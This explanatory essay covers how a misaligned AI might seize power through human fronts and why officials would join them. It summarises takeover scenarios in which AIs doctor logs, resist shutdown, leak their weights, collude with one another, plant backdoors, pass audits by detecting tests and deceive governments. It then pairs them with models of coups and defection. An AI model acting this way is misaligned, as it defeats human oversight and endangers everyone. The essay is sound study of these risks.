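# Defection to human factions fronting for a misaligned AI

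## What does it mean for a misaligned AI to act through a human faction?

An AI system that sought political power could work through a company, party or government headed by people, rather than act in its own name. The officers and officials whose support decides such contests would then face what looks like an ordinary choice between human rivals. Writers on AI risk have raised this possibility, often in passing. Political scientists have studied for much longer why people abandon one government for another. Neither group set out to answer who would join such a faction, or what those people would know when they joined.

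Suppose a general commands the brigade nearest the capital. An envoy from an opposition party asks him whether his troops would stay in barracks if the party occupied the ministries after a disputed election. The party is three years old and has done astonishingly well. An AI system plans its strategy, raises money for it by trading on the markets, and writes a different message for each kind of voter. The party's leader gives the system instructions every morning and believes he controls it, but it follows them only while they serve its own goals. The general doesn't know this. He knows the party uses AI, but so do its rivals, and he is weighing the leader's character, the leader's promises and the odds.

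The AI in this story is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. The party is a front, which is a human-led company, party, government or armed group that serves the goals of a backer outsiders see only in part or not at all. Here the backer is the AI; in older cases it was a foreign state or a secret service. The general belongs to the elites, the people whose support a government needs and who could give it to a challenger, such as officers, ministers, senior officials and heads of large firms. He defects if he leaves the side he has served and joins the challenger. He is bandwagoning if he defects because he expects the party to win and wants a share of the rewards or fears punishment. He could also defect out of conviction or over an old grievance.

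A party can use AI heavily without being a front for it. Even if an AI writes all of a party's speeches, the party is still its leader's if the leader's wishes prevail whenever they differ from the AI's goals. This makes fronts hard to recognise, because the two may not differ for long stretches.

### Why a power-seeking AI would use people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need a broad workforce. An AI that wanted what those people provide would have to get their cooperation or do without them.

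Much of that cooperation depends on legal and institutional roles that people fill. The law generally treats an AI system as something a person or a firm owns, so the system cannot own a building, sign a lease or hold an officer's commission. A human can do all of this on its behalf. The bank then honours the director's signature and the sergeant obeys the colonel, and neither has any reason to ask where the idea came from.

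A human challenger also causes less alarm. An AI that announced its own bid for power would probably unite people who agree on little else, whereas a new party divides a country along existing lines. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the Forethought report, called this a classic strategy of "divide and rule", in which the AI offers greedy people chances to increase their own power and gains influence as they do. The commenter believed that the conquistadors had done the same. The comparison fits only in part, because the Tlaxcalans who marched with Cortés against the Aztecs had openly allied with a dangerous partner, whereas a front hides who is behind it.

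A front may not need many active supporters. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Such a takeover needs only a few people to act, as long as many others stand aside. The general in the example is one of those others, and he could help the AI take power without giving an order.

Human partners also have drawbacks. They talk, they quarrel over money, and any of them may discover that an AI is backing them and tell someone. An AI with enough robots and automated offices might not use human partners at all, and Forethought expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to replace human workers even in armies. Fronts therefore make most sense in a period when an AI can plan better than the people around it but still needs them to do physical work and sign documents. Nobody knows whether there would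 be such a period or how long it would last.

### Four forms a front could take

The simplest form is a company that its AI runs in practice. Directors still meet and sign, but the system chooses the products, hires the staff and drafts the resolutions, and the directors can no longer judge any of it. A useful test of whether the company is a front, rather than one that merely uses a lot of AI, is whether a refusal by the board would change what it does. In a front, the system would route the same decision through a subsidiary or wait for a more pliable board. Such a firm could own data centres, fund candidates and pay lobbyists. The people who joined it would be managers, investors and perhaps a retired minister, and they might never think of themselves as having taken a side.

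A leader who depends on AI advice is a less visible case because no institution has to change. Forethought describes a head of state who relies on an AI's strategic advice to decide which AI systems to place in the military and which of them would help in a coup. That AI is assumed to serve the head of state, but if it were misaligned, the same dependence would let it pick the systems that are supposed to keep the leader in power. A commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* thread says that anyone who attempts a coup is likely to be reckless, and gives as one example "executing plans your AI advisor gave you that you don't fully understand". Many rulers have depended on a minister or a general in this way, but they could usually consult a rival minister. It is less clear that a second copy of the same AI would give an independent opinion.

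A state might also host an AI for advantage, supplying electricity, computing hardware and legal protection in return for weapons designs, intelligence or economic growth. The state may not be a front at first, since a government can bargain hard with a system it distrusts and stay in control of the arrangement for years. It becomes a front when its policy serves the AI's goals while the rest of the world still sees a sovereign government. In this case the possible defectors include foreigners, such as scientists who emigrate, officers of a weaker neighbour, or whole allied governments that switch sides.

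The last form is a network of hired people, which may have no leader. A lawyer registers a firm, a courier moves equipment, and a retired colonel writes a threat assessment, each for a paying client. The network needs much less loyalty from its members than a party does, and most of them would not know they belonged to it. It would be weak when it needed people to take risks, because someone hired for a few hours of work has no reason to risk execution for a client.

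### Who knows?

A person's knowledge affects both what they are choosing when they join and what could change that choice. Participants are witting if they know who the backer is and unwitting otherwise. The leader and the people who join can each be witting or unwitting, which gives four combinations.

| | Those who join do not know | Those who join know |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader does not know** | The opening case. The leader thinks he commands a tool, and the general thinks he is backing the leader. | A security official reads the party's server logs, works out that the AI steers the leader, tells nobody and joins because he expects it to win. |
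| **The leader knows** | A company's founder has struck a bargain with the firm's AI. The managers and investors think they are following the founder. | A government openly hosts an AI on agreed terms, and officers of a neighbouring army cross over because of what the AI can do for that government. |

Followers seldom know more than their leader, but the top right cell could arise where technical staff are closer to the system than the politicians are, or where the AI approaches a follower behind the leader's back. The bottom left cell is the most familiar from human espionage. A few people at the top deal with the backer, and everyone else works for the faction's stated cause.

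Real cases would be less tidy than the table. Some members of a party could be witting while others are not, and a member may know only part of the truth. The general may know that an AI writes the party's strategy but not that the AI's goals differ from the leader's. Or he may suspect that they differ without realising that the AI will still be there when the leader has gone. Someone counts as witting only if they know that the AI's goals direct the faction. If knowing that an AI is involved were enough, almost everyone in politics would be in the right-hand column.

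Forethought's report gives one reason to expect unwitting leaders to be more common than knowing ones. According to the report, people who fail to align an AI without realising it might use it to attempt a coup, whereas fewer people would use an obviously misaligned one. That seems right for a cautious plotter. A desperate one who faces prison if he loses office might accept an AI he does not trust, but the report does not explore this possibility.

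### Three situations that look the same from the barracks

A general who sees a human leader with a remarkably capable AI can't tell from that alone whether the leader is using an obedient AI to seize power, the AI is using a leader who thinks he is in charge, or the two have formed an alliance on agreed terms.

Most of the Forethought report concerns AI that obeys a small group. In the forum post announcing the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare this danger with AI takeover by telling two three-step stories. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI, and the AI ends up seizing power. The stories differ in the second step, where the AI is either misaligned and takes power for itself, or controlled by a small group and takes power for them. An outsider would see much the same events in either story.

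A case in which the AI obeys a human faction can also become one in which the faction fronts for the AI, without any visible change. Forethought describes how a chief executive could plant secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. He directs his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, that generation does the same for its successors, and eventually the loyalty reaches military systems. No other human needs to know. But the executive knows only what his AI workforce tells him, and if the first generation was misaligned, the loyalty it passed on may not be to him. Forethought's report warns that outside auditors could find secret loyalties very hard to detect, and the executive may be no better able to detect them.

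Finnveden, a co-author of the report and a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in the comments that plotters would be especially exposed. He wrote that a person who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check, because most humans oppose the plan. The argument is strongest for a conspiracy of five people. A party with millions of voters and a large paid staff could hire auditors without revealing much, and its leader would have less excuse for being deceived.

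An open alliance should be easier to identify because the partners admit to it, but a public treaty would not show which partner had more power. A leader also has reasons to misdescribe the relationship. He may call an ally a tool to reassure his officers, or a tool an ally to frighten his enemies. The three situations differ when the human and the AI want different things, because an obedient AI gives way, a misaligned one does not, and allies bargain. Until such a conflict occurs, the general has little evidence of which situation he faces. Even knowing this would not automatically tell him whom to prefer. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, that a human who took over the world with AI could plausibly be the worse outcome, partly because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better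 than a randomly selected person would.

### Human takeover or AI takeover?

Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* discussed the boundary between the first two situations. The discussion began when one reader objected to working on the problem at all, arguing that a human coup that ended the race to build AI might be good news if a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. On those figures, the coup would be worth having whenever the chance of AI takeover exceeded 10 per cent, provided that the coup was as likely to happen where AI would otherwise take over as where there would otherwise be no takeover.

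Finnveden accepted part of this. He would expect much less remaining risk from AI after a successful coup, because the AIs had been able to take a country and had handed it to the person who gave the orders. That suggests alignment was working. He rejected the proviso for the same reason. If the AIs could be trusted that far, AI takeover had probably been unlikely all along, and the coup had mostly replaced futures in which nobody would have taken over.

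Another commenter replied that the handover is weaker evidence than it seems, because a misaligned AI that found it convenient to take over the United States using humans might go on finding them useful for some time afterwards. Finnveden conceded the point ("Yeah, I suppose") and said it raised a problem of definition. He described a case in which the AIs are almost certain to end up in control but, because it is convenient for international politics, are using a human leader who believes he is in charge. Finnveden asked, "does that count as human takeover or AI takeover?"

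He did not choose between the two classifications. He wrote that if the case counts as AI takeover, his argument holds, and AI takeover is much less likely after a genuine human takeover. If it counts as human takeover, the argument fails, because an AI takeover would then be quite likely to follow. The total risk is the same either way. Suppose 100 coups each leave a human in the presidential palace, and in 30 of them the AI later pushes him out. If we count by who prevails in the end, there are 70 human takeovers, and none leads to an AI takeover. If we count by who is in the palace the next morning, there are 100 human takeovers, and 30 per cent lead to an AI takeover, but the AI ends up in control of the same 30 countries.

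That settles the matter for someone adding up risks from a distance, but it helps the general much less. In Finnveden's puzzle case, the top row of the table, the leader does not know, and nobody in the barracks has the information that the first count requires. The general can only count by who will sit in the palace, and he has to answer the envoy before anyone can tell whether his country is one of the 30.

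## What do published takeover scenarios say about fronts and those who join them?

The most detailed accounts of an AI taking power through people are scenarios, fictional narratives in which forecasters trace one chain of events month by month. Three of them share fictional characters and discuss fronts at some length. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems outgrow its ability to check them. It has two endings, one in which the United States slows down and one in which it keeps racing. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong. In it, OpenBrain has close rivals and its misaligned AI resists a shutdown. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by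 Alex Kastner, the AI secretly obeys the company's chief executive.

For a general whom an envoy is asking to join a front, four facts matter in each scenario: who fronts for the AI, who knows the AI is behind the front, why others join, and what happens to them.

| | Who fronts | Who knows | Why others join | What becomes of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, host states | More than a dozen governments | Leaders know which AI they use, but not its plans | Fear of American dominance, military parity, personal gain | The AI bargains without them; authoritarian regimes fall |
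| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain, then the US government | Nobody, though some researchers suspect | Fear of China, excellent advice, money | They die with everyone else |
| AI Futures Project, chief executive | Nobody, if the AI is as loyal as he believes | The chief executive alone | Admiration, useful advice, political ties | Officials keep their titles and lose their power |

### An offer to several dozen governments

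In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, OpenBrain's most capable system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and works to hide them. After a leaked memo reveals researchers' suspicions, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, examine each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, so the results are ambiguous, but the President decides that it is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to switch it off. By then, Agent-4 has quietly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and has formed a secret partnership with the leading Chinese AI, later renamed Deep-2.

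Agent-4 can either try to disempower humanity or become dangerous enough that people have to bargain with it. Governments are useful for both because they have data centres, infrastructure, weapons and leaders it can influence. It spreads its weights across the internet so that any state with enough hardware can run it, then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries.

Agent-4 identifies itself in the message and claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes that leaders have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they have more reason to distrust Washington, which is building a superintelligence that would turn every other country into a permanent client. It says that a country that hosted it would match the United States in technology and weapons for now, and could press Washington to stop building the superintelligence.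 It promises that the host could watch everything it did and shut it down at any time, and warns that countries that declined would fall behind those that accepted. To leaders it thinks open to temptation, Agent-4 adds that its abilities can also serve personal and political ends.

This candour does Agent-4 little harm, since the American findings are already public. It also encourages leaders to compare Agent-4 with American supremacy. A leader who would probably refuse if the question were only whether Agent-4 is safe may not refuse if it seems the safer of the two. The assurance about the plug is weaker than it sounds, because a government can switch off its own copy but not the copies running elsewhere, and Agent-4 later hides backdoors in whatever military software it can reach.

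The United States answers by threatening any government that harbours Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and wide trade restrictions. Its rival offer to governments that turn Agent-4 away is a share in a fund of 15 per cent of America's AI-relevant computing power, along with access to a version of Elara-3 far more capable than the public one. In exchange, they must let American auditors inspect their large data centres for traces of Agent-4, and the United States agrees to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. The closest allies also get limited voting seats on the committee that oversees American AI.

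All of those allies accept, as do some other countries. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4. They object that the fund would leave them dependent, running an American system on American terms with no guarantee of access to later and better models. The shares would also be small. If thirty countries split the fund evenly, each would get half of one per cent of American capacity.

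The hosts know that America will eventually surpass them because it has more computing power, even with Agent-4's help, so they side against the likely winner in the hope of forcing a halt before that happens. This is not bandwagoning, because an official who cared only about ending up on the winning side should have taken the American offer.

The hosts then commit to Agent-4 in steps, and no leader in the story ever faces a single decision about whether to put an AI in power. They first give it low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly assists hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates, and some governments bring it into their cyberdefence and policing, after which crime drops sharply. When war looks almost certain, many governments put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles.

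### Knowing which AI, but not what it wants

The hosts are only partly aware of what they are helping. They know that they are running Agent-4 and that American evaluators distrusted it, but they do not know about its pact with Deep-2, its work for the crime syndicates or its preparations for a takeover. Agent-4 and Deep-2 spread doubts about the American tests through chatbots and disguised online accounts. The AI Futures Project scenario attributes part of the AIs' success to motivated reasoning, because leaders who already resented American power had a reason to believe that the tests were political.

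China's leaders know less, although the company that runs their AI is more careful. Its experts lean towards thinking Agent-4 is well aligned, largely because Deep-2 has steered them to that view. The company still worries about sabotage, so it freezes every copy of Agent-4 that it knows about. But it keeps Deep-2, which it regards as its own system. Deep-2, which is secretly helping Agent-4, continues to run the company's research and before long also runs a substantial part of the country's military technology.

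### How the hosts lose their protector

By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. An Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States strikes back at Iran but goes no further, so the world war that might have let the two AIs win doesn't happen. They approach Elara-3 instead and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 will get a quarter, and Elara-3 will manage the other quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

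Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments about the treaty limiting AI development, which is the public half of the bargain, but not about the division of space. The three AIs together design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both halves. The AI Futures Project scenario gives three reasons why other leaders allow this: they think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AIs easily trick them, and they see few alternatives to war.

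The consequences depend on the form of government. Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders realise too late that their AIs have betrayed them. Countries join a world government led by the United States, presumably including Brazil and India, which had hosted Agent-4 to avoid American dominance. Agent-4 bears its hosts no malice, but it has no further use for them because it has secured what it wanted by other means.

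### A government that never changes sides

*AI 2027* contains an early version of the host-state idea. In the scenario's August 2027, American officials plan for an AI that goes rogue, and the intelligence agencies worry most that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. The officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In the race ending, the US government protects the AI, so it never needs a foreign protector.

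After the memo about Agent-4 leaks, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The evidence is inconclusive, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 has the company's emails and internal messages, and it manages the committee with great political skill. It knows what evidence would make the members call a halt, and it makes sure they never see any.

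Cabinet members, powerful legislators and military leaders soon talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. Its advice is better than anyone else's, and it tells politicians what others want so that they can make trades. It could plausibly stage a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through the political establishment. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs convince Beijing of the same about the United States. The two sides' AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans. The commanders set aside their unease about taking people out of the loop, and investors put trillions into factories that AI manages.

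In 2029, the two countries make a false peace by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one that serves only the goals of its two predecessors. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors. The ministers who trusted Agent-5 die along with the dissidents who warned against it, so even a purely selfish official would have had good reason to resist if he had known what he was helping.

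Nobody defects in this ending. The officials stay in their government jobs and often believe they are defending their government against China. Anyone trying to win them back would first have to convince them that they were working for the AI.

Earlier accounts left people even less to decide. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described a world in which AI systems run factories, investment firms and law enforcement, and mostly monitor one another. A misaligned system there would gain from joining a takeover only if the others joined too. Christiano compared this with a human revolt or coup. Each system may behave because the others would crush a lone rebel, or all may rebel because each expects the rest to do so, and a war could trigger a revolt among systems that had been obedient. In this version, only machines face the choice an officer would face in a coup,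 whether to join. In a cautionary tale on a similar theme, the directors of an AI company admit on a mountain retreat that they have come to depend on their own product, but profits are soaring and they carry on, though the finance chief alone eventually leaves.

### The chief executive's supporters

In AI Futures Project's chief-executive scenario, a human directs the AI instead of fronting for it. OpenBrain's head orders an unmonitored AI to train secret loyalty to him into all the company's systems. He needs a few submissive employees to grant him access, and he tells them he needs it for a confidential investigation into insider threats.

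From then on people have ordinary reasons to support him. The AI writes his speeches, promotes flattering stories about him and sabotages his rivals at decisive moments. A politician with close ties to him wins the presidency in 2028 and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to him, until the President's role is only ceremonial. The public gets prosperity and new medicines, and a personality cult forms around him.

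Rival chief executives suspect that OpenBrain's AI has a hidden loyalty, and the government lets their own AIs audit it. The audits find nothing wrong because OpenBrain's AI can detect when it is being tested and can disguise its inner workings. Officials attribute the rivals' complaints to envy, which is partly correct.

The audit could have come back just as clean if the AI had been serving itself. Kastner grants that the two cases look "basically identical from the outside", and suggests that the risk of a disloyal AI might deter the executive, who at least knows he is taking it. His supporters have the same evidence in both cases, but their prospects are very different. A minister who joins can expect favour for as long as he pleases the executive if the AI is loyal, but if it is not, the executive may be gone within a few years, and whatever replaces him will have no obligation to the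 minister.

Kastner also considered a larger plot that included the chief security officer or the head of alignment. He thinks such a plot might be more likely than a lone attempt because it would have more ways into the company's systems and face fewer potential whistleblowers. But powerful AI might make most human allies unnecessary. He adds that dictators have exploited people who knew little of the overall plan. An AI behind a front could bring the few people best placed to expose it into the plot and keep its other helpers unaware of it.

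### How much can a story establish?

A scenario writer has to decide who gives each order and why nobody stops it, which exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. The finished scenario may show that a path is coherent, but not that it is likely. If it needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance. But other scenarios could reach the same ending, so a low chance for one doesn't mean the overall risk is low.

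Deceived supporters appear in all three of these stories, but this would count for more if the writers had worked independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events of the 2026 scenario, the idea of Consensus-1 in that scenario came from *AI 2027*, and Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's report on coups.

In a comment published with AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo calls its upheavals and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, but he thinks the United States might simply have raced on and won, or a world war might have broken out. The scenario's author finds it hard to say whether the deal between the AIs would hold, and followed the branch in which it does largely because that was easier to model. The betrayal of the host states, the story's clearest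 warning to anyone tempted to join, depends on that choice.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but it still compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than its writers to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also explains that, when it was published, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

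Published scenarios give few probabilities, and these are for related questions. Christiano put the probability of the outcomes he described in the "tens of percent" and called his conclusions somewhat speculative. Members of AI Futures Project guess that, if no AI takes over, a chief executive has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of using AI to become dictator. Their estimate therefore excludes cases in which the executive is fronting for the AI.

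Readers of the chief-executive scenario questioned persuasion most. One wrote that there was plenty of research on nudging large categories of people, but saw no evidence that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing, except perhaps through blackmail. Another doubted that subtly slanted media could improve a would-be dictator's odds more than tenfold, say from one to a thousand to one to a hundred. This reader became less sceptical after learning that the AI in the story far exceeds any human politician. Kastner replied that an AI only as good as the best politicians might succeed if it also knew what everyone wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way.

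The objection is serious for a front that needs one specific general to stand aside. It applies less to the story of the host states, which respond to an offer that appeals to interests they already have. It also applies less to *AI 2027*, which deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything. *AI 2027* argues that its plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the committee, which had already decided that the AI was probably safe, but harder to believe of commanders who give up control of their weapons.

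On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* asked how control of resources passes from companies to the AIs. Another reader answered that it passes once the AI commands enough military power to stop others from taking those resources. Until then, people own and guard the data centres that an AI uses, and its position depends on whether they cooperate.

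The people who join a front hardly appear in the three scenarios, and none of the scenarios shows an individual, such as a general, deciding whether to join. India accepts Agent-4 and the Pentagon accepts Agent-5, each as if it were a single decision-maker. No minister resigns over the decision to host Agent-4, no colonel refuses to hand over his drones, and no officer of a threatened government defects. The scenarios trace a contest between states and AI systems, which is a good reason to simplify.

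## How do elites decide when to abandon a government?

Social scientists have long studied how individuals decide whether to change sides, which the takeover scenarios leave out. Their models start from the fact that a challenger's chances depend largely on how many people join it. A general who dislikes the government may therefore stay with it for years if he thinks his colleagues will stay, and one who has served it contentedly may leave within an afternoon if he thinks they will leave.

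### One general's arithmetic

Suppose the general whom the envoy approached scores each possible outcome. A ministry under the new government would be worth 10 points to him, and joining a failed rebellion, which would mean prison or a firing squad, would be worth −20. If he stays loyal and the challenger wins, the new rulers would retire him, which would be worth −5. These figures are illustrative.

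| | Challenger wins | Government survives |
|---|---|---|
| **He joins** | +10 | −20 |
| **He stays** | −5 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the challenger wins, joining is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, and staying is worth −5p. He does better by joining when

10p − 20(1 − p) > −5p,

which simplifies to 35p > 20. His joining threshold, the lowest chance of victory at which he gains by joining, is therefore 20/35, or about 57 per cent.

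A challenger can recruit people whom it makes worse off. If it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, joining is worth −2 to the elite member and staying is worth −3, so he joins. He would still have been better off if the challenger had never appeared, and that remains true until its chance of winning reaches two-thirds.

Both sides can try to move the threshold. If the government doubled the penalty for a failed rebellion, the general would wait until the challenger had a 73 per cent chance of winning. If the challenger threatened loyal officers with a punishment of 20 points instead of 5, he would join at 40 per cent, even without a better offer.

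The envoy asked the general only to keep his troops in barracks, not to join the challenger. Suppose standing aside earns the general 2 points if the challenger wins and takes away 4 if it loses. He would then stand aside once the challenger's chance of winning passed 36 per cent, but would join outright only once it passed 67 per cent. On these figures, a challenger can get an officer's neutrality while it is still more likely to lose than to win.

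So far the general has treated p as something he can only estimate. But he commands the brigade nearest the capital, so he is probably pivotal, meaning that his own choice noticeably changes the challenger's chance of winning. If that chance is 50 per cent without him and 70 per cent with him, joining is worth 1 point and staying is worth −2.5, so he would join.

### Ten commanders

Most officers have less influence and give more weight to who has already defected. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled such choices by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before he does. At that point, he begins to expect that he will gain more than he loses by acting.

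The general's 57 per cent can be converted into a threshold of this kind. If the challenger starts with a 10 per cent chance and each commander who defects adds 10 percentage points, the general will join after five others have. A colleague with a bitter grievance might be willing to defect first, while one with a comfortable pension might wait for nine others.

Suppose ten commanders will each defect once a certain number of others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first defects unprompted, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, until eventually all ten have defected. But if the second commander's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would defect, even though the other nine commanders' thresholds hadn't changed.

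Granovetter imagined two almost identical crowds of 100 people in a square. Newspapers would report one as a crowd of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what they do as a group. This applies to armies as well, since one that has stayed in barracks for thirty years may have needed only one more willing officer to mutiny.

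Knowing people's average threshold, the number of others who must act before they join in, doesn't help much either. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting were normally distributed around 25, and varied the standard deviation. Below about 12, around six people rioted at most. Just above that, nearly everyone did, because the wider spread gave enough people low thresholds to keep the riot growing.

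Whether a crowd riots also depends on luck. He imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where people's thresholds were evenly spread. About 37 per cent of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent would contain one person willing to start but nobody willing to follow just one person. About half of the crowds would produce at most one rioter, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot.

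Personal ties can change whether someone joins. Suppose a man will join a riot only if half the crowd has, and 48 out of 100 people have joined. If 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are among them, and he counts each friend double, he perceives a share of 52.5 per cent and joins. Officers have many such ties, to academy classmates and former subordinates, but these don't necessarily help the rebels. When Granovetter added friendships to simulations of the evenly spread crowd, the most common result was that the riot stopped at one person.

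This is hard to test on soldiers because nobody can measure a soldier's threshold with much confidence before he acts. Granovetter reported a test by David Dozier, who studied the spread of family planning through 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from 18 of the villages and used them to forecast adoption in the other five. His forecasts beat standard methods only when his equations explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and some of the information in those equations would not have been available beforehand. The result is encouraging for the general idea, but the villagers did not risk execution by adopting contraception, as soldiers can by defecting.

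### When everyone hides what they think

In a simple cascade, people can see who has joined, but under a government that punishes dissent, they may not know how many of their colleagues would like to join. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) built a model of revolution around preference falsification, his term for expressing in public a political preference one does not hold in private.

Each person in the model considers the reward or punishment for publicly supporting a side and the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. As a side grows, supporting it brings more reward or less punishment. People ignore the benefits of living under a better government because they have almost no influence over which government they get.

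People act on what they expect others to do, so the same private opinions can sustain either complete loyalty or complete revolt. In one of Kuran's worked cases, everybody publicly supports the government, though many privately prefer the opposition. If people come to believe that the opposition has the support of more than 20 per cent of society, with influential people counting for more, its support grows until it is unanimous. If they believe it has less, its support shrinks back to nothing.

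In Kuran's model, growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself, because the discontented keep quiet. Something must also change what people expect others to do, or what they gain by switching sides. Kuran mentions that foreign money could help an opposition reward its supporters, which reduces the support people must expect before they start switching sides.

The Iranian revolution is his main case. In September 1977, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure, sixteen months before he left the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Khomeini nevertheless tried to shape expectations, especially about the army. He told his followers that the soldiers sympathised with them and urged them not to fight back even when troops fired. In Petrograd in 1917, the Tsar's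 friends and enemies had all thought the garrison reliable until it fell apart when it met the crowds.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the theory to the 1989 collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe, where people's silence had misled both their rulers and one another about how vulnerable the governments were. He concluded that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

This makes the theory hard to refute, since it explains surprise by appealing to opinions that nobody could see at the time. Much of the evidence about those opinions also dates from afterwards. Iranians who had rushed to join the Shah's party later said they had resented it. Some surely had, but Kuran himself points out that after a revolution people have good reason to claim that they opposed the old government earlier than they did.

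Kuran's model fits palace coups less well. His definition of revolution excludes coups without popular participation, and he assumes that even the most influential individual carries very little weight. In his model, a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a remote peasant, but neither is pivotal, as the general is in a coup.

### Making a coup look finished

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. His case studies separate coups by the top, middle and bottom of the military. Ghana is the main example (Anderson 2016, Lawfare), and another chapter covers the Soviet coup of August 1991.

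About half of all coups fail. To explain why some fail and others succeed, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as most of the others. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that this is hard for officers because they cannot easily tell whether a coup in progress is succeeding, and they face great danger if they choose the wrong side. An officer may therefore abandon a government he likes because he thinks the rest of the army already has.

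Plotters can exploit this by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. If the officers believe it, they join too, which makes the claim true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review of the book in the journal Australian Outlook.

This gives plotters a reason to seize a radio station before they have defeated anybody. A colonel who gets a private call from the rebels hears their message but does not know what they have told other colonels. If he hears them on national radio, he knows that every other barracks has heard them too. He also knows that the government has failed to stop the broadcast, which is some evidence that the rebels are strong.

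Plotters who control the broadcaster can still fail if their message is unconvincing. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow and controlled state television. But the vice-president's hands trembled at their televised press conference, and that evening the news showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and denouncing them. The coup collapsed within three days.

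In the dataset, Singh finds that success correlates strongly with the plotters' ability to project control and make victory look inevitable. Australian Outlook's review notes that success also correlates with the plotters' rank. Both findings fit his theory, since a chief of staff can call commanders to a meeting and present the coup as settled, which a sergeant cannot do. But generals also command more troops than sergeants, and plotters who are already winning can more easily make victory look inevitable. Correlations alone cannot separate these explanations, so the case for his theory depends heavily on the interviews, in which participants recall what they believed on a confusing day, possibly decades earlier.

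### Slightly different guesses

A coordination game often has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. Economists developed global games to predict which outcome will occur, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin did much of this work. In these games, each person has a slightly different private estimate of the situation. In versions about regime change, people estimate the government's strength.

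The general's payoffs can illustrate the reasoning if we measure the government's strength by the share of its commanders it can lose without falling. If everyone knows that this share is 40 per cent, all the commanders may defect or none may, because either choice makes sense for each commander if the others make it too. In a second version, each commander has only his own nearly correct estimate of the share, and he defects if that estimate is below some cutoff.

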